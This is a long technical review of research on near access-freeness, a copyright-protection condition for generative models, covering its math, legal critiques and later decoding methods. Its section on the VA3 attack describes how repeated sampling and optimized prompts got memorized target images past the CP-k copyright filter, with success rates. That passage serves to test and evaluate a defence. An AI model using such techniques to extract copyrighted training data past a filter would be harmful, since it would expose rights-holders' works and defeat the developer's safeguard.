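# Research responses to near access-freeness, the copyright guarantee of Vyas, Kakade and Barak

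## The 2023 guarantee and how it works

Near access-freeness (NAF) is a mathematical condition on generative models, the systems that produce text, images or code in response to a prompt. It is meant to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) introduced the condition in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, along with algorithms for building models that meet it. The condition compares the model with a second one trained without the work. If the two behave almost alike, the first cannot copy the work much more often than the second, which could reproduce it only by luck. Legal scholars later disputed whether the condition fits copyright law, and other researchers attacked one of the algorithms. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy the condition and still enable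 verbatim copying.

The proposal responds to concerns about memorization, a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data. In *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Barak (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book, and the model produced the sentences that follow it in the book. Someone who gets code or a picture from a generative model can't easily check whether it copies anything. Vyas and colleagues address only this risk in the outputs, not whether developers may train on copyrighted works, which is mostly a question of fair use.

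### What a plaintiff has to prove

Direct proof of copying is rare, so US courts usually infer it from two facts: the defendant had access to the plaintiff's work, and the defendant's work has substantial similarities to original elements of the plaintiff's. *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out this test. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see, read, hear or copy the work. If the similarity is striking enough, the plaintiff doesn't need separate proof of access. Together the two facts raise a presumption of copying, which the defendant can rebut by proving independent creation. In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, write identical poems without copying.

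Copyright also protects only expression. The U.S. Code's *§ 102. Subject matter of copyright* excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation, so a model may learn a plot device or a painter's style from protected works. For this reason, Vyas and colleagues treat a single work, roughly the size of one model output, as the protected unit, and never an artist's whole body of work.

### The definition and the bound

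Write p(y|x) for the probability that model p produces output y on prompt x, and let C be a copyrighted work in the training data. For every such C, whoever applies the definition has to supply a safe model, safe_C, trained without access to C. The obvious candidate comes from running the same training procedure again with every item containing C removed. The model p is k_x-near access-free on prompt x if, for every C,

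Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k_x

where Δ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Vyas and colleagues use two such measures. The max divergence is the largest value of log₂( p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) ) over all outputs y that p can produce, so one bad output is enough to make it large. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the same logarithm over outputs drawn from p. Both come out in bits.

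With the max divergence, the guarantee takes two steps to derive. If the logarithm never exceeds k_x, then p(y|x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(y|x) for each single output y. Now add up these inequalities over all the outputs that are substantially similar to C, and call that set V_C:

p(V_C|x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(V_C|x)

Under the event bound, the probability of copying C is at most 2^(k_x) times the probability that a model with no access to C would have produced something similar anyway. Suppose that second probability is 2^(−100). A k_x of 10 bits then limits the probability of copying to 2^(−90), which is negligible, while a k_x of 100 bits gives a bound of 1, which is no protection. An acceptable k_x therefore depends on how much information the work contains, and a tolerable value for an image could be useless for a short poem.

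The summation step works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to specify which ones belong to V_C. This is convenient because courts have never settled on one test of substantial similarity.

The KL version is weaker because it bounds only an average, which can be small even when the value for a rare output is very large. Vyas and colleagues therefore also assume that the logarithm stays within a fraction ε of its mean except with probability δ. This changes the exponent to (1+ε)k_x and adds δ to the right-hand side. Because δ remains however unlikely the safe model is to copy, it must be very small for the bound to be useful.

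The later proofs depend on the distinction between fixed and prompt-dependent bounds. A model is k-NAF, with a fixed bound k, if k_x ≤ k for every prompt x, including prompts that nobody has tried yet. A prompt-dependent bound k_x holds only for prompt x, and for some prompts it may be so large that it rules out nothing. The two 2023 algorithms give prompt-dependent bounds.

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) had already proposed a way to measure copying in bits in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*. The two sides in a lawsuit each write a computer program that generates the disputed work. Only the plaintiff's program may use the original, but both can use facts, ideas and other unprotected material without adding to their score, which is the program's length plus a small penalty for running time. The difference between the scores is the "derivation similarity" of the two works. In the telephone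 directory case, both programs would need nearly the same list of entries, so the difference is close to zero, which agrees with the Court's finding of no infringement. Vyas and colleagues point out that their k corresponds to derivation similarity if log₂(1/p(y)) is read as the length of the random string a generative model needs to produce y. However, derivation similarity was meant for judging two finished works, while NAF constrains a model before it has produced anything.

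### Building a model that satisfies it

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work is impractical when there are millions of them, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the data into two halves and train a model q₁ on the first and q₂ on the second. In the simplest case, each work appears in only one training item. Any work C is then in at most one half, so at least one of the two models was trained without it, and that model serves as safe_C. The remaining step is to find a model p that stays close to both q₁ and q₂.

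The first algorithm, CP-Δ, combines the two directly. For the max divergence it takes the smaller of the two probabilities,

p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the KL divergence it takes the geometric mean, √(q₁q₂), again normalized. A memorized passage is likely under one model and wildly unlikely under the other, so it nearly vanishes from the combination. The bound comes from Z. The minimum is never larger than either q₁ or q₂, hence p(y|x) is at most q₁(y|x)/Z(x), and likewise for q₂, which gives k_x ≤ log₂(1/Z(x)). And Z(x) equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models, a quantity that runs from 0 when they agree completely to 1 when they share no outputs. If the two models barely overlap on some prompt, k_x blows up there.

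A small example in the paper illustrates the mechanism. The training data has one copyrighted work, C₁, in its first half and another, C₂, in its second, and there are no prompts. Model q₁ outputs C₁ half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution q that both models have learned and that never produces either work. Model q₂ does the same with C₂. At C₁ the two probabilities are 1/2 and 0, so the minimum is 0, and the same is true at C₂. At every other output y, both models assign q(y)/2, so the minimum is q(y)/2. These minimums sum to 1/2, and dividing them by 1/2 gives exactly q, so the combined model never copies either work. Each ordinary output is now twice as likely as it was under q₁ or q₂, so the divergence from each model is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The example is favorable because the two models agree perfectly outside the memorized works.

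For whole texts or images, CP-Δ is hard to run, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. The second algorithm, CP-k, needs only samples and probabilities. It starts from any model p, which can be one trained on all the data, and draws an output y. If log₂( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) is at most a chosen threshold k for both q = q₁ and q = q₂, it returns y; otherwise it draws again. In a single round, then, a given y comes out with probability at most 2^k · q(y|x). Let ν(x) be the acceptance rate, the share of draws that pass. Only accepted outputs count, so the final probability is the single-round probability divided by ν(x), and

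k_x ≤ k + log₂(1/ν(x))

At an acceptance rate of one half, the guaranteed bound is the threshold plus 1 bit. At one in a thousand, it is the threshold plus about 10 bits, and each output takes about a thousand draws. The k in the algorithm's name is only a setting, unlike the fixed bound k in the definition. The guarantee varies from prompt to prompt because the acceptance rate does.

### The 2023 experiments

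Vyas and colleagues presented their experiments as a proof of concept, using models that are tiny by present standards. The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs. They added many copies of two other pictures, which stood in for copyrighted works and made up about 2% of the enlarged set, and trained diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. The model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, and each model trained on half the data reproduced the picture in its half. CP-k with a threshold of k = 500 rejected 3.5% of samples, and none of 2,000 outputs from the filtered model copied either picture. The log-ratios formed two separate clusters, and the planted pictures made up the upper one, so a threshold between the clusters removed those pictures cleanly. Finding no copies in 2,000 outputs is still compatible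 with a copying rate of up to about 0.15%.

A bound of some 500 bits may still be useful against verbatim copies, even though it lets a model produce an image with about 2^500 times the probability that a safe model gives it. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 color values, and the best models of the time needed about 2.5 bits to encode each, or 7,680 bits in all. A safe model faithful to the data would therefore produce one particular image with a probability of about 2^(−7680), and multiplying that by 2^501 still leaves less than 2^(−7000). But infringement requires only similarity. If each color value may move by up to five steps on its 256-step scale, a change few people would notice, one picture has more than 2^10,000 variants. If each variant had a probability of 2^(−7680), the total would exceed 1, so this arithmetic yields no bound on near-copies. The evidence on near-copies is the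 2,000 samples and the visible gap between the clusters.

In the second experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 125 million and 350 million parameters on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. They applied CP-Δ token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The table gives the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and the expected k_x per token.

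| Model size | Loss, original models | Loss, minimum | Loss, geometric mean | Expected k_x, max divergence | Expected k_x, KL divergence | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.70 | 0.508 | 0.166 | 3.637 |
| 350M | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 0.228 | 0.058 | 3.225 |

The combined models predict slightly better than the models they combine, probably because averaging two models helps. But each of those models was trained on only part of the data, and the table has no figure for a single model trained on all of it.

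At 350M parameters, the expected k_x for the max divergence is about 7% of the entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token. This suggests, roughly, that each token reduces the safe model's chance of reproducing a passage by far more than it loosens the bound, so the risk of copying falls exponentially with length. But that holds only if k_x stays near its average, which it probably doesn't for memorized text. If q₁ has memorized the next word and q₂ gives it a 1% chance, k_x for that token is about 6.6 bits. Vyas and colleagues concede that their assumptions will not strictly hold, and they did not count copies in the text experiment.

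### How it differs from differential privacy

Readers who know differential privacy (DP) will find the definition familiar. DP is a property of a training procedure that limits how much any one training item can change the resulting model. Formally, a procedure T is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and for every model p that could result,

e^(−ε) · Pr[T(D′) = p] ≤ Pr[T(D) = p] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) = p]

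In differential privacy, the probabilities are over the randomness in training, so private training methods usually have to add noise. NAF restricts only what the model outputs, and CP-Δ and CP-k add no noise to training. NAF is also one-sided, because it limits how much more likely p can make an output than the safe model does, but not how much less likely.

Suppose a model trained on a certain picture outputs it once in a thousand tries, and a model not trained on it does so once in a million. A two-sided condition would require p to stay close to both, but p's probability of outputting the picture must differ from at least one of theirs by a factor of about 32 or more. Because the actual condition is one-sided, CP-Δ can stay near the lower probability, and it outputs the picture about once in a million tries.

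Vyas and colleagues justify the weaker condition on the grounds that protecting privacy and protecting copyright are different aims. A few leaked bits can reveal a medical diagnosis, however the output words it, but reproducing a few bits of a novel does not infringe its copyright.

### Limits the authors stated

The guarantee requires that at least one of the two models was trained without the protected work. If copies of one poem land in both halves of the data, both models may memorize it, and the minimum of two high probabilities is still high. Developers therefore have to put all items that share protected expression in the same half. Removing near-duplicates will not always achieve this, because one work may quote another at length. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping the data by content or by author. Alternatively, if a work appears in at most m items, splitting the data into m +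 1 parts guarantees that at least one part lacks it, though each model then has less data to learn from. Vyas and colleagues expect any such process to be approximate in practice, but sufficient for most works.

The guarantee does not cover the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights may still contain the entire training set, and someone who obtained them might extract it.

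The guarantee also does not prevent copying when the prompt contains the work. If a user pastes in a text and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the event bound still holds. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to pasting a copyrighted text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software.

A copyright defendant normally argues that their work is not substantially similar to the plaintiff's. NAF would support a different argument, that the defendant's work is close to one produced without access to the plaintiff's. Vyas and colleagues consider this the stronger guarantee, but they say it is an open question how far courts, lawmakers and regulators will accept it.

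## Legal objections and the first attack, 2023 to 2024

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) argued that courts should not use NAF as a test of infringement. They treated NAF and differential privacy as two forms of algorithmic stability, the idea that a model is safe if leaving any one work out of its training data would barely have changed its outputs. In 2020, two of the four critics, Roi Livni and Shay Moran, had helped propose differential privacy as a safeguard against copying.

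Both conditions support the same argument. If Bob says that Alice plagiarized his work, Alice can answer that she would probably have produced hers even if she had never seen his. Elkin-Koren and colleagues find this standard both too strict and too lenient, because it tests for influence, while infringement requires taking protected expression without permission or a legal excuse such as fair use.

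### Lawful uses that the condition suppresses

Authors may draw freely on ideas, methods, facts and works whose copyright has expired. They may sometimes reuse protected expression too, for example in a parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues cite the case of Jay Robert Nash, who published a theory that the gangster John Dillinger had survived his reported death, with evidence such as differences between Dillinger and the corpse. CBS drew heavily on Nash's books, and a court found no infringement because the theory and the evidence were unprotected facts.

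If a book like Nash's is the only source of its theory in the training data, only one of the two half-data models learns the theory. CP-Δ takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, so it suppresses the theory along with the book's wording.

How much this matters depends on the size of k, because the bound still allows a model to reproduce small ideas and facts. If the safe model states some fact once in a thousand tries, another model can state it every time with a k of about 10 bits. A parody that repeats several lines of a song needs a far larger k, although the Supreme Court held in 1994, in a case about 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", that a parody can be fair use. Expired copyrights are the easiest problem to fix. Elkin-Koren and colleagues grant that a definition can separate protected from unprotected data, and a developer could put public-domain texts in both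 halves of the training data.

A developer might also try to loosen the condition by choosing safe models that were trained on the work but use it only lawfully. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that this fails because a NAF model has to stay close to all of its safe models. Suppose the safe model for a song was trained on the song and often writes parodies of it, while the safe model for an unrelated novel was trained without the song. The novel's safe model gives the parody almost no probability, so the NAF model must too, even though the parody takes nothing from the novel.

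### Infringement that the condition misses

The opposite problem arises when a model learns protected expression from a work other than the original. Elkin-Koren and colleagues take their example from a Supreme Court case about Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince. Goldsmith had authorized a single illustration by Andy Warhol based on the photograph, but Warhol made 16 works from it. If a training set contains Warhol's portraits but not the photograph, both the model and a safe model can still learn Goldsmith's expression from the portraits. An output that reproduces it may infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if Warhol's portraits were fair use.

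Fictional characters make this worse because they appear in so many works. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann asked the image generator Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora" and got pictures with the features of Indiana Jones. Some courts protect a sufficiently distinctive character apart from any one picture. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Adi Haviv, Elkin-Koren and the other three critics point out that a model can therefore infringe without memorizing any particular image. NAF treats each picture as a separate work. Leaving one picture of Indiana Jones out of the training data changes little when hundreds of others remain, and randomly splitting the data puts some of them in both halves.

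Cohen agrees with both criticisms but calls their target a straw man, since nobody proposed to reduce all of copyright law to a privacy condition. Cohen argues that a mathematical guarantee should give sufficient conditions for avoiding infringement. A guarantee that is too strict blocks some lawful outputs and leaves room for improvement, but one that is too lenient fails at its only purpose. Cohen therefore concedes that any such guarantee must deal with expression that recurs across many training items.

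The straw man charge is only partly fair. Vyas and colleagues warned that their work could not rule out infringement in all settings. But they wrote that their definition "reduces the task of determining a copyright infringement" to choosing an acceptable k and a suitable safe model. This is close to the position Elkin-Koren and colleagues attack.

In the July 2023 revision of their paper, Vyas and colleagues mention the critique, which had circulated earlier that year, in one sentence. They quote its finding that using privacy as a standard for infringement could undermine the purposes of copyright. The sentence appears in a passage on how NAF differs from differential privacy, so they seem to have read the critique as support for that distinction. They do not answer its objections to NAF itself.

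### The trouble with duplicates

The leniency problem would disappear if developers could find every item that shares protected expression with a given work. Lee and colleagues doubt this is possible, because developers would have to find every copy and every similar work. Even plain duplicates are hard to catch. Many text datasets from before 2021 were supposedly free of them, but stronger filters later found items that occurred more than 60,000 times. Vyas and colleagues had suggested splitting the data into one more part than there are copies, which would require 60,001 models for a passage with 60,000 scattered copies.

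Cohen attributes the same practical objection to Peter Henderson and colleagues, who published *Foundation Models and Fair Use* in 2023, and considers it justified. Preparing a clean enough dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible to Cohen but expensive. That might be enough for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a modest amount of extra data, but Cohen calls the task hopeless for training a large model from scratch.

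Vyas and colleagues had proposed two ways to avoid the problem. One is to train the safe model on a small dataset of licensed or uncopyrighted material. Cohen objects that a licensed work may itself derive from someone else's, as Warhol's portraits did, so a model trained on it could still copy expression that the license does not cover. The other is to train the safe model only on data from before the protected work existed. This rules out copies and derivatives, but the safe model for a novel from 1997 would be trained on nothing written since. A NAF model has to stay close to the safe model, so it would have trouble writing about anything more recent.

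### "I would have produced it anyway"

Lee and colleagues' main objection concerns the law itself, so perfectly clean data would not answer it. They write that it is no defense to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else if you had not copied it from the plaintiff. They cite a 1936 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Hand wrote that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew by some magic, that person would be an author and could copyright the poem. Others could not copy that poem, though they could still copy Keats's. Someone who copied the new poem would therefore infringe, even though they could have copied the same words from Keats.

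Independent creation is a defense only if it actually happened. When a songwriter sued the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love", the group produced a tape of themselves composing it. A developer whose training data lacks the plaintiff's work can make a similar argument, although it may be hard to prove that the data included no derivative of the work. The developer of a NAF model usually cannot make this argument, because the model was trained on the work, even though it behaves much like one that was not. Good faith is not a defense either. A court held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" after finding that he had subconsciously copied an older song.

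Cohen accepts this objection and calls it the sharpest criticism of NAF. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model. Cohen concludes that access, after which NAF is named, is a distraction, and that NAF protects only by making similar outputs rarer.

Lowering the chance of copying is still useful, since a developer with fewer infringing outputs faces fewer lawsuits. But suppose NAF limits the chance of copying a certain photograph to one in a billion per image. A service that makes ten million images a day could produce a copy about once every hundred days, and the guarantee would be no defense in a lawsuit over that copy.

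### Predicting a rate and judging an output

Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, separates two questions. The prospective question is how often a model will produce infringing outputs, and the event bound helps to answer it. The retrospective question, which a court has to decide, is whether a particular output infringes.

The low rate of similar outputs is nearly irrelevant to the retrospective question. A judge or jury can compare the output with the original directly, and it would be a fallacy to find them less similar because similar outputs are rare. Once the court knows that the model had access and how similar the works are, NAF also provides little evidence about whether copying occurred. Chiba-Okabe finds that NAF does matter in one situation, when nobody knows whether the developer trained on the work and the plaintiff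 offers the similarity as evidence that it did.

Let δ be the court's estimate, before it considers the similarity, of the probability that the model had access. Chiba-Okabe writes the NAF bound as a factor e^ε, which is the same as 2^k in the earlier notation. Any given degree of similarity is then at most e^ε times as likely with access as without it. By Bayes' rule, the similarity can multiply the odds of access, δ/(1 − δ), by no more than that factor. Converting the odds back into a probability gives

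P(access | similarity) ≤ e^ε·δ / (1 + δ(e^ε − 1))

For ε = 0.1, a prior of 0.50 rises to at most about 0.525, and a prior of 0.95 to at most about 0.955, so the court learns almost nothing about access from the similarity. This hardly helps the defendant when the prior is 0.95, because the court was already nearly sure of access. Chiba-Okabe expects such high priors to become more common as developers train on ever broader collections of copyrighted works.

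An ε of 0.1 is only about 0.14 bits, far below the bounds that Vyas and colleagues reported for whole images. At 10 bits the factor is 1,024, and even a prior of 0.01 could rise to about 0.91. The effect on evidence is therefore strong only for models that satisfy NAF with a very small ε.

Chiba-Okabe finds the effect ethically questionable where it is strong. Developers often keep their training data secret, and authors who suspect that a model was trained on their books may have little evidence except similar outputs. According to Lee and colleagues, plaintiffs suing OpenAI in 2023 argued from this kind of evidence. A tight NAF bound would weaken that argument even if the developer had used the books, so the condition could make training data less transparent without changing the use of the works.

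### The VA3 attack

The legal critics assumed that NAF algorithms make copying rare. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) tested whether CP-k, the algorithm that filters a model's outputs by comparing probabilities, still makes copying rare when a user is trying to get a copy. Its Virtually Assured Amplification Attack relies mainly on repetition, since NAF limits the probability for a single output but not the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with a probability of at least σ, at least one of T independent tries succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − σ)^T. At a success rate of 1% per try, about 459 tries give a 99% chance of a copy.

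Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-4, a public text-to-image model, on two datasets, each split in half. One had 833 captioned Pokémon pictures, and the other had 5,000 captioned web images per half, taken from the LAION-mi collection. They chose five target images per dataset to stand in for copyrighted works, and repeated each until it made up 1% of one half. As in the 2023 method, they trained one model on each half. Each output of the model under attack came from one of these two models, chosen at random, and CP-k then filtered the results. Nikhil Vyas, the NAF paper's first author, supplied the CP-k source code.

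The attacker submitted prompts 100 times for the Pokémon model and 500 times for the LAION-mi model, and kept the output most similar to the target. Some prompts were the target's original caption, and others combined a machine-written caption with suggested keywords. Li and colleagues also used full access to the models to search automatically for prompts that made copies more likely to pass the filter. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the filter accepted 5% of outputs for Pokémon and 10% for LAION-mi.

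| Prompt | Pokémon, one try | Pokémon, 100 tries | LAION-mi, one try | LAION-mi, 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.40% | 13.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Machine-written caption with keywords | 0.84% | 22.84% | 0.84% | 34.84% |
| Optimized prompt | 8.52% | 77.36% | 2.64% | 56.12% |

The filter worked against ordinary use. With the original Pokémon captions, it cut the share of single tries that counted as copies from 47% to 0.40%. On LAION-mi, the original captions produced no copies through the filter even after 500 tries, and the result was the same when the filter accepted 30% of outputs. But the captions with keywords did produce copies, and writing them requires the target picture but no access to the model's weights.

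These percentages are averages over only five images per dataset, and the success rate probably varied a good deal between images. If every Pokémon target had the same 8.52% chance per try, 100 independent tries would succeed almost every time, not 77% of the time. Li and colleagues identified copies with an automatic similarity score, which does not establish infringement. They set a separate cutoff for each target at a percentile, such as the median, of the scores that its original caption produced.

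Cohen considers the single-try success rates more important than the amplification. Prompts of a few words, with nothing copyrightable in them, were enough to reach rates of 0.40% and 8.52%, which are far from negligible. Cohen suspects that copies passed the filter because the fine-tuned model produced the repeated target so readily.

Cohen also has reservations about the attack, because the attacker already knows the target and is trying to reproduce it. With a text model, such an attacker could paste in the work and ask for it back, and the resulting copy would be the user's fault. Cohen thinks the image experiments avoid this problem because their prompts were so short. But the attacker's knowledge of the target still limits what the experiments show about accidental copying. The optimized prompts came from a search that used the target image, so an innocent user is unlikely to type one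 unless, as Li and colleagues warn, someone finds such a prompt and shares it. The original captions are a better guide to accidental copying, and the results with them were much weaker. Haviv and colleagues later asked researchers to report, for any copying attack, what the attacker knew beforehand and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work.

Another reservation is that Li and colleagues fixed the filter's acceptance rate, letting through the 5% or 10% of outputs with the lowest log-ratios, whereas CP-k as Vyas and colleagues defined it fixes the threshold k. If a prompt makes nearly every output much more likely under the attacked model than under the safe one, a fixed threshold would reject almost everything, while a fixed rate of 5% still lets through one output in twenty. Cohen therefore regards the results as strong but not conclusive evidence against CP-k.

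This objection is weaker than it first seems, because Vyas and colleagues suggested setting k to the median or another percentile of the log-ratios, which amounts to fixing the acceptance rate. Li and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the threshold. With either method, the guarantee is only a prompt-dependent bound, and the attack works by finding prompts for which that bound is too large to help. The experiments did not test a model with a fixed bound k for every prompt. Cohen later addressed that case with a proof.

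## Generation methods built on the guarantee, 2024 to 2026

CP-Δ is impractical for whole texts, and CP-k must discard outputs until one passes. Later methods avoid both problems by combining two models at each denoising step or token.

In 2024 Aditya Golatkar and colleagues published CPR, a method that lets a diffusion model draw on images retrieved from a user's collection. At each denoising step, CPR merges the model's prediction with that of a safe model that has no access to those images. Golatkar and colleagues proved a NAF bound for the result. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, also from 2024, Chen, Kairouz, Oh and Xu found that NAF was hard to use as a measure of substantial similarity and that differentially private training had serious drawbacks as a way to guarantee NAF.

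### CP-Fuse

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, kept the 2023 setup of two language models, q₁ and q₂, trained on separate copyrighted material, and changed the rule for combining them. For each new token, their method CP-Fuse looks for the distribution p that minimizes the larger of two quantities, one for each model qᵢ:

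KL( p ‖ qᵢ ) + log( p(text so far) / qᵢ(text so far) )

The KL term covers only the next token. The logarithm measures how much likelier the text so far was under the combined model than under qᵢ. The solution is always a weighted product, q₁^α · q₂^β, rescaled to sum to 1, and CP-Fuse searches a small grid for the weights at every token. CP-Δ, applied token by token with the KL divergence, keeps both weights at one half regardless of the text so far.

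That makes a large difference for memorized text. Suppose q₁ has memorized a passage and gives its next word a probability of 99%, while q₂ gives the same word 10%. The geometric mean is about 0.315 for that word and at most 0.095 for all other words together, because q₁ gives them a combined probability of only 1%. After rescaling, the memorized word has a probability of at least 77%. CP-Δ repeats this calculation at every word, however long the copying has gone on, whereas CP-Fuse takes the preceding text into account. After three such words, the text is almost a thousand times likelier under q₁ than under q₂, so CP-Fuse shifts the weight to q₂, which gives the next memorized word only a 10% chance.

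Abad and colleagues prove that CP-Fuse has a "balancing property". When the text so far is more likely under one model, CP-Fuse either draws the next token from the other model alone or draws it so that, on average, the text's log-probabilities under the two models become equal again. CP-Fuse takes its objective from NAF and minimizes it one token at a time. But the balancing property is not a NAF bound, because it does not limit the divergence, which can still be large on a prompt where the two models disagree.

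Abad and colleagues counted copies, which Vyas and colleagues had not done in their text experiment. They split each dataset into two parts of 3,000 examples and deliberately overtrained a 7-billion-parameter model on each part, making 50 passes so that it memorized the examples. Llama 2 models wrote short stories and abstracts for mathematics papers, and StarCoder models wrote Python code. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches with the training data among the worst 5% of outputs. Each range covers the results for the two parts.

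| Method | Python code | Math abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the examples | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| MemFree | 157–165 | 99–111 | 59–64 |
| CP-Δ, token by token | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |
| Model trained on the other part | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |

MemFree, a filter that blocks short runs of training text, often let copies through with an added space or a misspelling. CP-Fuse copied only a little more than a model that had never seen the examples, as NAF requires. CP-Δ came close to CP-Fuse on stories but not on code, where it scored about 1.00, the maximum, on the plagiarism detector JPlag, compared with 0.03 for CP-Fuse.

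CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, against 42% and 43% for the two models it combined. Its stories scored 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, the same as theirs. But those models were badly overfitted and 2.17 is a low score, so the experiment doesn't show how CP-Fuse would affect the quality of a well-trained model's output. Abad and colleagues also gave CP-Fuse increasingly long openings of memorized stories, and exact copying stayed roughly level. They did not test what happens when copies of a work appear in both parts of the data, which was the critics' main practical worry.

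### Anchored Decoding

Few developers have two good models with known and separate training data. They are more likely to have one strong model whose training data may include anything. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs this "risky" model with a smaller safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Vyas and colleagues had suggested this kind of safe model, which can be used for every protected work at once if none of those works got into its training data.

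The combined model should stay as close as possible to the risky model without straying too far from the safe one. For each token, Anchored Decoding finds the distribution p that minimizes KL(p ‖ risky) subject to KL(p ‖ safe) ≤ b, where b is the budget for that token. The answer is a weighted geometric mean,

p = safe^w · risky^(1−w) / Z

with Z again the normalizing constant. If the risky model is already within the budget, w is 0 and the token comes from the risky model unchanged. If the budget is zero, w is 1 and the token comes from the safe model. In between, a short numerical search finds the smallest w that fits.

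The KL divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens. So if the token budgets add up to at most K, the whole output's divergence from the safe model is at most K for every prompt. Anchored Decoding therefore satisfies NAF with a fixed bound, unlike CP-Δ and CP-k. The bound is in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

They set an allowance a per token and let unused budget carry over, so the budget for token number t is

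b = max( 0, a·t − divergence spent so far − deduction )

With an allowance of 1.5 nats per token and no deduction, ten tokens that use 0.2 nats each leave 14.5 nats for the eleventh. To set the deduction, the method compares the log-probabilities that the two models give each token of the prompt, and averages the five largest margins by which the risky model's is higher. A famous opening therefore produces a large deduction. If the deduction is 6 nats and the allowance is 1.5 per token, the first four tokens of the answer come from the safe model alone. He and colleagues added the deduction because copying in their tests clustered at the start of the output.

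The two models have to split text into the same tokens, but most safe models split it differently from the popular risky ones. For this reason, He and colleagues trained their own safe model, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens of open text, using the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1. For other pairs of models, they built a version of the method that works byte by byte.

### Results on six model pairs

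He and colleagues took excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, asked the models to continue them, and scored the overlap with the real text on six measures. For each method, they computed the percentage it closed of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. At 100%, a method copies no more than the safe model. They set 75% as the threshold for high protection and compared the best quality each method reached above it. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and fluency is a language model's rating from 1 to 5.

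Their main competing methods were CP-Fuse and TokenSwap. Prashant and colleagues published TokenSwap in 2025. As He and colleagues describe it, TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from a small model and leaves the rest of the large model's distribution unchanged. The idea is that small models memorize less, so the swapped words interrupt a memorized passage. The table gives factuality, then fluency.

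| Safe model | Risky model | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
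| Comma 7B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.37 / 4.30 | below threshold | 0.56 / 4.46 |

In the first pair, Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.52 and 4.04, so Anchored Decoding lost almost nothing on either score. It ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone. The byte version was about 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, mostly because of the deduction. CP-Fuse's low scores are weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use, because it was designed for two equally good models and here it balanced a strong one against a weak one.

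A 75% reduction is an average, so individual outputs can still contain plain copying. With Comma 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, an allowance of 3 nats per byte meets the 75% threshold, with a reduction of about 77%. But a sample that He and colleagues print for this setting reproduces four consecutive sentences of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* almost word for word.

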